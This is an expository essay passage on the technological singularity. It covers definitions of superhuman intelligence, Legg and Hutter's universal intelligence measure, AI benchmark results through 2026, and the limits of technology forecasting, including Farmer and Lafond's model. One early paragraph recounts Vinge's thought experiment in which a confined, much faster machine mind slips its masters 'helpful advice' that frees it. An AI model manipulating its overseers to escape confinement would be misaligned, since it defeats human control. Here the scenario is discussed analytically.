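The kind of ignorance is different as well. Vinge's forecaster fails for lack of intelligence, so a smarter one might do better, whereas general relativity fails at the centre however clever its user is. Weatherall explains that the standard model of a rotating black hole also contains a surface called a Cauchy horizon, beyond which no amount of information about the past determines what happens next. This seems closer to what Vinge wanted than the centre does, because curvature stays finite there. But even a perfect reasoner with perfect knowledge of the past couldn't predict what happens beyond the horizon, and Vinge never claimed that about the technological singularity.

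Physicists can also estimate how far the breakdown extends. According to Weatherall, a satisfactory account of the breakdown must, at least in some cases, tie it to a particular region outside which general relativity remains adequate. For the Sun's mass, the estimate above gave a region much smaller than a proton, and astronomers can predict the orbit of a star around a black hole without knowing what happens at the centre. Nobody has drawn a similar boundary around the technological singularity. A forecast of which companies will exist afterwards might be worthless while a forecast of the Earth's orbit remained sound, but the comparison with a black hole gives no way to tell which forecasts between these extremes would still be reliable.

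## What counts as smarter than human

The definition of the technological singularity depends on the point at which a machine becomes smarter than people, but nobody has a formula for calculating that point. One mind might outdo another by thinking faster, by having more helpers, or by having thoughts that the other could never have. Vinge believed that most speculation about superhuman minds had concentrated on speed, and that thinking about minds of a different quality would lead to better guesses about the world after the singularity.

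### A dog's mind at high speed

Vinge drew the distinction in his 1993 essay while arguing that people could not keep a superhuman machine safely locked up. He asked readers to imagine living under house arrest, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over several years, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Five years for the prisoner would be less than three minutes for the masters.

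Vinge called this kind of fast thinking weak superhumanity, since the prisoner has an ordinary human mind and a great deal of time. Strong superhumanity would be more than a human-quality mind running faster. Vinge found it hard to say precisely what it would be like, but he asked whether a thousand years of dog life, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. At a million times the normal speed, those years would take less than nine hours, and there is little reason to expect any such insight from them. Vinge added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up, so the obstacle is how the mind works rather than the fact that it began as a dog's.

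The dog example somewhat understates the value of speed. A dog can't write anything down, so it would start its nine-hundredth year knowing roughly what it knew at the start of its tenth. People record what they learn and build on it, and in a few thousand years they went from clay tablets to computers without their brains changing much. A sped-up human would gain far more from a thousand years than a sped-up dog would.

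In one of the mailing-list posts by Finney and colleagues, Vinge applied the distinction to uploads, which are scanned human brains that run as computer programs. He thought that the most conservative form of uploading would give only weak superhumanity. The uploads would not become much greater within themselves and, even if immortal, would remain within the limits of the original design. People outside would still be dealing with a form of superhumanity, because they would see only how much the uploads got done in a week.

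Vinge's 1993 essay describes some features of strongly superhuman minds that greater speed alone would not provide. They would probably communicate at widely varying rates, some far faster than speech or writing. They could copy and merge parts of themselves, and a single self could grow or shrink to suit the problem.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three forms that a superhuman mind could take: speed, collective and quality superintelligence. Speed superintelligence is close to Vinge's weak superhumanity, since it does what a human mind does but much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), a blog post, quotes Bostrom's example of an emulated brain that runs 10,000 times faster than a biological one and could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times,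 it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. These figures are about right, since four hours at the lower speed equal about four and a half years of thinking. Bostrom also writes that a mind running 10,000 times faster could watch a dropped teacup sink towards the carpet for several hours, but a one-metre fall takes a little under half a second, which would seem like about an hour and a quarter at that speed. The outside world would still seem very slow. A chemist with such a mind would wait 27 subjective years for a reaction that takes a day.

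A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, explains that it does best at tasks whose parts its members can work on simultaneously, and that its makers can improve it by adding members or organising them better. The summary compares this with speed, using the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person whose mind ran ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching together would find it only a bit sooner than one. The summary suggests that a fast mind could do anything a comparable group could at least as well, because it could do the parts one after another and would lose less time to communication. A group's members bring different knowledge and approaches, but a single fast system could also try different approaches at different times.

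*Quality superintelligence*, an online reference entry by Pablo and Leo, follows Bostrom in defining the remaining form as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". This corresponds to strong superhumanity. Bostrom explains it by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a certain mental capacity with people who lack it. It is also the hardest form to quantify. Ten times the speed or ten times the staff has a clear meaning, but *Superintelligence 5* points out that it isn't obvious how to multiply quality by ten.

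Bostrom thought that the differences between the three forms of superintelligence might not last. A fast mind, a large collective and a mind of higher quality are suited to different tasks, so they differ in what he calls direct reach. But each could eventually create the others, so their indirect reach is the same. This assumes that the first mind can already do research on minds. A dog would never design a mind of higher quality, however fast it thought, but a team of fast human-level engineers might.

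The reasons to expect machines to surpass human brains mostly concern speed and numbers. According to *Superintelligence 5*, computer components are about ten million times faster than neurons and can exchange signals about two million times faster, and a designer can use any number of them because they don't have to fit inside a skull. Engineers could also copy a digital mind as often as they liked and let the copies share memories. The ability to edit its software is more directly relevant to the quality of its intelligence, but only if somebody knows which edits would be improvements.

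### A measure that nobody can compute

Vinge and Bostrom describe superhuman minds without giving a way to score them. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two artificial intelligence researchers, proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They condensed some 70 definitions of intelligence they had collected into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then expressed each part of that phrase mathematically.

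In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads, winning a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent agent notices after a while and changes its guess. Almost any game, puzzle or exam fits this pattern.

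The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

where the symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
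- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence, a number between 0 and 1.

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can print it. A long string of random digits usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum, so a 3-bit environment has a weight of 1/8 and a 20-bit environment has a weight of about one millionth. An agent that earns a tenth of the reward in the 3-bit environment therefore gains more than ten thousand times as much as one that earns the full reward in the 20-bit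 environment and nothing elsewhere. This is why Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score. *Universal Intelligence* ranks it below an agent that keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought and usually repeats the best one.

Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people say 10 when asked what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth is 58. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10, and the weights in the sum give higher scores to agents that make the same kind of choice.

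Nobody can compute the score exactly, because nobody can compute K. To know that a program is the shortest one that produces a given description, someone would have to run every shorter program and see that none produces it. Some of those programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones (the halting problem). A program that has run for a year might run for ever, or it might print the description the next day. The best anyone can do is find a short program that produces the description, which shows that K is no larger than that program's length.

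*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests substituting Levin's Kt complexity, which also counts how long a program takes to run, so that a search can give up on slow programs. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests a Speed Prior, which gives more weight to environments that a computer can simulate quickly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that the original is "only a theoretical definition" and works on an estimate that researchers could use on real programs. Legg and Hutter were not troubled that their definition was only theoretical. Mathematicians likewise still define a random sequence as one with no pattern at all, although no finite set of tests can rule out every pattern.

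A more serious difficulty is that K depends on the programming language. Switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one into the other. This hardly matters for a long program's length, but every bit halves a weight, so a 100-bit translator could change some weights by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Jan Leike and Hutter himself concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the resulting measure of intelligence is entirely subjective.

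The formula also takes no account of speed. The environment waits for the agent's move, so a mind that has the same thoughts a million times faster gets the same score, and a sped-up dog scores the same as an ordinary dog. A fast mind could think longer before each move, but this would raise its score only if it led to better moves. The measure therefore tracks strong superhumanity better than weak, though it may track neither well. *Universal Intelligence* concedes that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in processing input from the human senses. If so, a machine could beat people on Υ without being better than them at anything they care about.

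### Whether intelligence is one scale

In 2017 two writers argued against any such ranking. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" that intelligence has many dimensions, which makes "smarter than humans" meaningless. His examples included a squirrel, which can remember for years where it put thousands of acorns, and a pocket calculator, which is already exceptional at arithmetic. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" that no mind is truly general, and that human minds are specialised in being human just as an octopus's mind is specialised in being an octopus.

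Psychologists have argued for a century about whether intelligence is one ability or many. As *Universal Intelligence* recounts, Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he attributed this to a general factor that he called g. Louis Thurstone instead counted seven primary abilities, and J. P. Guilford counted 120. Many psychologists now accept a hierarchy with g at the top and more specialised abilities below it. This work is less useful for judging machines, because Spearman's correlation was found in people, whose brains all have roughly the same design, whereas a program can be superb at chess and unable to do anything else.

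Chollet supported his argument with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method does better than random guessing on average across all possible problems. The theorem is correct, but it gives every problem equal weight, and almost all possible problems lack the patterns found in the problems people face. Legg and Hutter's weights build in an assumption that such patterns exist, which allows some agents to score higher than others. Chollet could fairly answer that this was his point, and that a mind is intelligent only relative to some set of problems.

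Even so, the comparison doesn't need a single scale. If a machine scores higher than the best human at each task that matters, nobody needs to decide how to weigh chess against poetry. Likewise, an agent that earned more reward in every environment would have a higher Υ whatever weights anyone chose. Bostrom's (1998) definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* has this form. It requires an intellect that far outdoes the best human minds "in practically every field", including wisdom, social skills and creativity in science. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, wrote of creatures that surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension".

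This answers Kelly's charge of meaninglessness, but somebody has to decide which tasks go on the list. The test also doesn't rank a machine that is better than everyone at physics and worse than most people at comforting a friend. If "every" is taken literally, people aren't smarter than squirrels, because squirrels are better at finding buried acorns. Bostrom's "practically every" avoids that absurdity but makes the threshold vague.

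The threshold of beating people at everything may also come too late. A machine that beat people only at science and engineering wouldn't meet it, yet could replace human brains as the main source of new technology, which is the change that made the singularity worth naming. Kelly and Chollet are right that machines will probably not pass people in everything at once, but that change could happen while people are still better at some things.

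### Firms and markets as superhuman minds

Chollet also thought that most human problem-solving ability is in civilisation, not in individual brains. Damien Sullivan had taken that thought further in the 1998 debate, in a post of 13 September that Finney and colleagues include. He argued that superhuman minds already exist and that the singularity has happened, or that people are living in it. Language, writing, money and law allow people to form large, long-lived and flexible firms, which carry out projects too complex for any one person to grasp. Sullivan had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. He described the market as an ocean of minds in which organisations form and dissolve as people need them. One such organisation sent a few people to the Moon and broke up when nobody could keep paying for it.

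Sullivan claimed that a chief executive's decisions draw on more prior thinking than any one person could do, and that their consequences are superhuman in complexity as well as scale. He did not claim that a firm is conscious in some superhuman way. The fact that firms make stupid mistakes doesn't refute his claim, since individual people make them too. He thought direct links between brains would transform the lives of individuals, but above that level he expected mainly greater efficiency in the same type of process that Western economies already use.

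Firms do some things better than any person. They work on thousands of parts of a problem at once, keep going after their founders die, and combine more specialised knowledge than anyone could learn in a lifetime. Bostrom, writing in the same year, nevertheless denied that companies or the scientific community are superintelligences. One of his reasons, that they are not intellects, comes close to settling the matter by definition. His other reason is that they do much worse than a human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community, only with one of its members, who then does the thinking.

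*Superintelligence 5* gives a more everyday example. If someone steals chewing gum from a shop in the American chain Target, an employee may try to stop the thief, but no faster than any other person would. The company used its intelligence to hire the employee and write the procedures, perhaps over months or years.

Large groups also have trouble combining their members' thoughts into one better thought. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played an online game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players. The group played far better than its average member and made Kasparov work very hard, but he won in 62 moves. A firm has an overwhelming advantage over one person at building an airliner because that work, unlike chess, divides easily into parts.

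Bostrom's 2014 book makes Sullivan's case harder to dismiss than the 1998 paper did, because it accepts collective superintelligence as a genuine form. It still excludes today's organisations, since a collective superintelligence must vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation across many very general fields. This threshold is relative to the present, and Bostrom allows that humanity may already be approaching it by the standards of the Pleistocene. A threshold that changes over time is hard to reconcile with the view that something special happens when a system crosses it.

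Vinge's test gives a clearer answer. Human brains still produce every idea that a firm has, so Sullivan's firms organise the old source of ideas rather than replace it. Vinge never ruled out that people and their networks could one day form a smarter-than-human intelligence. In his 1998 message he wrote that he found this scenario much more plausible than he had in 1993, and he expected it to bring "probably a very 'gentle' take off". But to count as smarter than human, such a network would need to have thoughts that none of its members could have, even with enough time and paper. Sullivan's examples don't show that any firm does.

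### What AI systems could do by autumn 2026

The strongest results of 2026 come from tests with definite answers. Chollet went on to help found the ARC Prize Foundation, whose ARC-AGI-3 test requires a player to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. In September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on its Standard harness and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, so the foundation uses 62.7% for comparisons. The Provider Adapter harness includes features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view.

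Either score is an enormous gain in six months, but neither shows smarter-than-human intelligence, because people can complete the test and a perfect score would only match theirs. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra had reached artificial general intelligence, which usually means human-level ability in every area.

FrontierMath Tier 4 doesn't have this ceiling. Its research-level mathematics problems would take specialists a long time, and no single mathematician is an expert in all the fields it covers. When the research group Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after a review that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI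 mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated. Astra can probably answer a wider range of hard mathematics questions than any individual person. But other people chose these questions and knew that each had an answer, while a mathematician doing research often doesn't know whether an answer exists.

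METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures something closer to ordinary work. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, though the model may be much faster. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a figure of 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered recent figures by up to 20%. By May it had estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It also described its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. The test therefore can't show how far ahead the newest models are. Even a 16-hour horizon wouldn't prove superhuman ability, because a skilled person can finish a task of that length and the model fails half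 the time.

AI agents have done less well on open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar results. Two case studies are a small sample, and neither used Astra. But both involve judging what is worth finding out and whether a result has shown it, an ability that tests with answer keys don't measure.

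By the list-of-tasks test, the systems of October 2026 are not smarter than humans, because they are ahead of the best people on some tasks, level on others and behind on at least a few. This result could change quickly. It also rests on fewer good measurements than it would have a year earlier, because the models have reached the top of the scale on several benchmarks.

### Vinge's dates and symptoms

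In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030. He gave exact years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things within thirty years for the past three decades. In 2010 he kept the same range and called the singularity the most likely outcome for the near future, barring a catastrophe. Nothing has refuted the range yet, and a little over four years of it remain. The essay's abstract contained a bolder prediction, that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. That deadline passed in 2023.

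Vinge based his dates mainly on computer hardware. Bostrom's 1998 paper estimated that matching a human brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. The fastest supercomputers passed the lower figure before 2010 and the higher one by 2022. Vinge also wrote that if the singularity were not going to happen, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because designers could not automate such complex work. Single-processor clock speeds did stall around 2005, but this was because of heat, and manufacturers kept raising total performance by using many processors at once. Some participants at a 1992 workshop that Vinge cites suspected that individual neurons do far more computing than most people assume, in which case even today's machines may fall short of matching a brain.

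He also listed symptoms that should appear as the singularity approached. Automation would take over increasingly high-level jobs, and truly productive work would be done by "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity", until the old predictions of technological unemployment finally came true.

Studies of employment differ on how far this has gone. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. They found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours in any of them, and could rule out effects larger than 1%. Both findings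 could be correct, because the Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when the systems were much weaker, and an average over all workers can hide a fall in the hiring of beginners. A shortage of jobs for beginners fits Vinge's shrinking elite fairly well, but it fits the unemployment he predicted less well, as the American study's title indicates.

More automation has not always increased output proportionately. According to MIT Sloan's article *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

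Vinge's other main symptom was that ideas would spread ever faster and even the most radical would quickly become commonplace. He recalled that a new idea took decades to reach the general culture when he began writing, but by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months. He admitted he might just be losing his imagination with age. There is little evidence on this. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, which is steady but far from instant.

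Neither symptom is strong evidence for a coming singularity. Machines have been taking over skilled work since the power loom, and ideas have been travelling faster since the telegraph, so both trends could continue for a long time under what Vinge called normal progress. The idea of machines smarter than people has itself spread slowly. Good described such a machine in 1965, and the subject became a topic for formal talks between the U.S. and China 61 years later, in September 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

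## How forecasting smarter minds differs from forecasting better tools

Forecasters can predict some kinds of normal progress fairly well without knowing which inventions will produce it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this on the costs of dozens of products, from transistors to beer. Their method uses very little information about each technology. It works because the people who develop and make these products have much the same abilities from one decade to the next, which would no longer be true if smarter-than-human minds did the work.

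### Forecasting a cost from its past

Moore's law has a general version, in which a technology's cost falls by about the same percentage every year. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line, because a 10% fall is the same size of step whether the cost is $100 or $1. Real costs wobble, so Farmer and Lafond treated the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

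where the symbols have these meanings:

- y_t is the logarithm of the cost in year t.
- μ is the drift, the average yearly change, which is negative if the cost is falling.
- n_t is a random shock, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ.

Many earlier forecasters drew a straight line through the past data and assumed that costs would return to it after a good or bad year. In a random walk, costs don't tend to return to a trend line. If a factory finds a cheaper process this year, next year's changes start from the lower cost.

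To forecast τ years ahead, someone takes the latest cost and continues the average change of the last m years. The variance of the error is

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the shocks. They are independent, so their variances add, and ten years of shocks have ten times the variance of one. The second term comes from uncertainty about the true drift. The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging m yearly changes, and any error in that average is repeated in every year of the forecast, so this part of the variance grows with the square of τ. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. With five past changes, the variance is 1.2σ² for a one-year forecast and 100σ² for a twenty-year forecast, of which 80σ² comes from the uncertain drift. With 33 past changes, the twenty-year variance is only about 32σ².

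Farmer and Lafond collected data on 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute. They dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity. Most of the remaining 53 were chemicals, and the rest included computer hardware, energy, household goods, food and DNA sequencing. Costs fell by about 2% a year for American milk, 10% for solar panels, 39% for transistors and 57% for DNA sequencing.

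For each past year, Farmer and Lafond then forecast costs up to twenty years ahead, using only the six years of costs up to that point. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs. The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large, because each year's progress tends to resemble the previous year's. Adding one number to the model to represent this, the same for every technology, made the predicted errors closely match the real ones. They chose that number to fit these same errors, which makes the match less impressive, though it did have to fit twenty different horizons.

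The test also favors the method because Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole record to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. However, the data include several sudden changes of trend, which were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. More than about eleven years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though fewer records were long enough to check this.

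"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" uses solar panels as its worked example. A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956, in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013. Over the 33 yearly changes used for the estimate, the natural logarithm of the cost fell by an average of 0.10 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The central forecast for 2030 works out to about $0.15 a watt, with a 95% range from about $0.02 to $1.20. The paper puts the chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at roughly 5%. The range is wide, but someone deciding whether to invest in solar power could use it.

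A forecaster can also use an experience curve, or Wright's law, which predicts cost from the total amount produced so far instead of from the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found this only slightly more accurate than predicting from the date. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, so the uncertainty doesn't come mainly from choosing the wrong curve.

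### What the forecast holds constant

The equations include no variables for the people whose work produced the costs. Anyone who extrapolates from the record therefore assumes that the following will stay roughly the same: who does the inventing, how fast they think and decide, what they want, and how institutions react to what they make.

Suppose a smarter-than-human mind takes over the design of solar panels. The 33 yearly changes record what human engineers achieved, so m, the number of changes available for the forecast, is zero for the new designer. The formula then divides by zero, which means the forecaster has no estimate of the new drift. After a year there is one change, but nobody can judge the size of the shocks from a single change. When a forecaster has to estimate the shocks as well as the drift, the expected squared error is finite only with four or more changes. Collecting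 those takes four years, and by then somebody may have replaced the designer with a better one.

Greater speed alone would disrupt forecasts less. If the designers thought ten times as fast and everything else kept pace, a forecaster could count ten years of progress for each calendar year. A three-year forecast for solar panels would then be as uncertain as a thirty-year forecast is now, and its typical error would be about four times that of a three-year forecast today. But everything else would not keep pace, because engineers also wait for experiments, deliveries and customers. A list of yearly costs does not show how much of the past progress depended on thinking and how much on waiting, so a forecaster could still extend the trend but would not know how many years of progress to count for each calendar year.

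If inventors' goals changed, the choice of what to forecast would change too. Cost per watt is a useful measure as long as someone wants electricity. Farmer and Lafond had a mild form of this problem, because television sets improved so much that early and late ones are hardly the same product, and because demand for cleaner and safer electricity had raised the cost of coal and nuclear power. A mind that had its own aims and controlled much of the world's research might stop improving the products people keep records of and improve things nobody had thought to measure. People might then forecast solar costs correctly and learn very little about the world they were living in.

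The model treats the actions of institutions mostly as shocks. The cost of nuclear power rose by a factor of two or three while solar power became far cheaper, and for several decades American experts' forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. But a ruling on reactor safety has little effect on the price of polyester, and because such shocks are partly independent, 53 products are better evidence than one. A smarter mind might change most technologies in the same year, and so might a law passed in a panic to stop it. The forecasts could then all fail together, even if each had done well on its own.

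Farmer and Lafond also found that the technologies that improved fastest had the largest shocks, though they knew of no reason to expect this. If the pattern continued, faster progress would be harder to forecast even if their model still applied.

### Bigger and better gadgets

*What is the Singularity?* contrasts a future with smarter minds with the more usual vision of a future full of "bigger and better gadgets". Flying cars and batteries that last for years would change what people own, but the same kind of people would design the next ones, so a forecaster could keep extrapolating from past progress.

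The essay's main evidence is the last comparable event, the evolution of human intelligence. Human brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, and the essay estimates that the genetic difference amounts to at most twelve million bytes, less than many computer programs. Someone who had extrapolated the size of primate brains over five million years would have predicted a somewhat larger brain, but not cities or written language. Modest changes in what goes into a mind, such as its size, speed or parts, can therefore accompany enormous changes in what it does.

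The essay also points out that people in the 15th century couldn't have predicted the 20th, even though human brains stayed the same in between. It concludes that people have even less chance of predicting what smarter minds would do. This is reasonable, but the example also limits how much harder smarter minds could make forecasting, because ordinary human invention already makes the world unpredictable over five centuries. Smarter minds would make the most difference to forecasts of perhaps five to fifty years, for which extending a trend is still somewhat useful.

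Comparing two imagined futures helps separate the effect of smarter minds from the effect of better tools. In one, a golden age that Vinge borrowed from Gunther Stent, computers become very powerful but then stop improving, and nobody creates a superhuman mind.

A forecast that extended Moore's law into that future would be badly wrong, but in a familiar way, because the drift would have moved towards zero, the direction in which Farmer and Lafond's longest forecasts tended to err. A few years of new data would be enough to correct the forecast, since the same kind of designers would still be at work, only on harder problems.

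The other future is Nick Bostrom's case of nanotechnology without superintelligence, which he and Vinge agreed would not be a singularity. Bostrom expected progress to be very fast by the standards of the time, but thought it would presumably take several years before people made most things this way. Even if machines could build any design, someone would still have to produce the designs.

In the reverse case, superintelligence without nanotechnology, he thought nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer within days, but important features of the world might still change radically in a very short time. So he decided whether to call something a singularity by whether it involved new minds, not by how powerful the tools were. Imagining nanotechnology alone helps isolate the cause, but he didn't expect that situation to last long. Nanotechnology would supply hardware more powerful than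 a human brain, and he thought superintelligence would follow fairly soon.

### Popper's argument about future knowledge

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow. His argument gives a reason to think that the arrival of smarter minds would make no difference to forecasting, since nobody could foresee the future even without them.

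The second premise rests on Popper's point that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Someone who had predicted the transistor's design in 1940, in enough detail for an engineer to build one, would have invented it that year. Popper applied this to calculating machines as well as people, since neither can know its own future results in advance. John W. Campbell turned down Vinge's story for much the same reason. If Popper was right, no society that does research has ever been able to foresee its future, and the same would be true of a society with smarter minds.

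Popper's argument applies to predicting what people will discover, which an ordinary forecast doesn't need to do. Farmer and Lafond admitted that forecasting innovation might seem a contradiction in terms, but they estimated a range for the 2030 cost of solar panels without describing any new kind of panel. Popper denied that his argument ruled out every prediction about society, and he allowed that economists could predict what would happen under stated conditions. One such condition would be that solar panel makers go on as before.

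Similarly, an insurance company can't tell which of its customers will die next year, but it can estimate how many because it has records of people like them. Statisticians call such a set of past cases a reference class. Human inventors are a reference class too. Nobody knows what they will think of next, but there is a long record of how much and how quickly they have improved things. Yudkowsky points out that humans have been the smartest minds around since *Homo sapiens* appeared, so the upper bound on intelligence has held for tens of thousands of years. Popper's limit applies to both human and superhuman inventors, but forecasters have a past record only for the human ones.

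However, "human inventors" is too broad a description of the people in that record. Most of the 53 technologies are products of 20th-century industry, with its laboratories, patents and mass markets. Medieval craftsmen had the same brains but no comparable record of steadily falling costs. A forecaster who relied on the craftsmen's record would have missed the Industrial Revolution, which needed no new kind of mind. Popper's defenders can therefore fairly say that reference classes have failed before.

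The difference is therefore one of degree. A forecaster in 1750 had a misleading record to work from, while a forecaster of smarter minds would start with none. If the same smarter minds worked for thirty years without being replaced, they would leave a record, and people could fit a trend to it without understanding a single design. But if better minds replaced them every year or two, no record would be long enough to fit a trend to.

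### Artificial intelligence as a normal technology

The argument so far assumes that someone creates a smarter-than-human mind. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that artificial intelligence will break the usual pattern in any future worth planning for. In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that it will change the economy over decades. A normal technology can still have large effects, since they count electricity and the internet as examples.

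Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages, each with its own speed limits: inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, people deciding to adopt those products, and reorganising work around them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argued that AI's effects will be slow even if its abilities grow quickly, and stressed that they were not predicting that AI would stop improving. As an example, they noted that air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the plain downsides of not modernising it. They also noted that hardly anyone was using "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, nearly a year after the first of them came out.

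In the strongest version of their case, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of the forecaster's assumptions would hold even if machines did much of the inventing. Doctors, regulators, managers and customers would still decide what to use, at human speed, and their wants would still determine what sold. Many limits on an AI system lie outside it, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

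According to Prospect, Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because machines would obviously outperform them. He predicted what hospitals would do directly from what a program could do. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction.

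Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, call its social impact over the next three to five years "anyone's guess", even if its abilities stood still. They think the technology itself is easier to predict. They found the technical predictions in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 looks like" eerily accurate, but its social predictions mostly wrong even in direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. They attribute the difficulty to complex interactions between technology and people, which would exist without any smarter mind, so they disagree with Vinge partly about why the future is hard to foresee.

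*AI as Normal Technology* also limits how far ahead it forecasts. It dismisses superintelligence, as usually described, as incoherent. But it describes a world with AI far more advanced than today's, in which controlling AI makes up a growing part of people's jobs, and it leaves open what comes after. Narayanan and Kapoor compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. They offer no forecast for a world with smarter-than-human minds, so they don't contradict Vinge's claim about it.

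Narayanan and Kapoor's later writing mostly applies the idea to particular fields. Their *At a glance* lists essays from 2026 on why AI won't automatically make legal services cheaper and why it has not replaced software engineers. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan said their framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. This leaves more room for doubt than the 2025 guide, which extended the thesis to AI systems that improve themselves. He still held that nothing a company achieved in its laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

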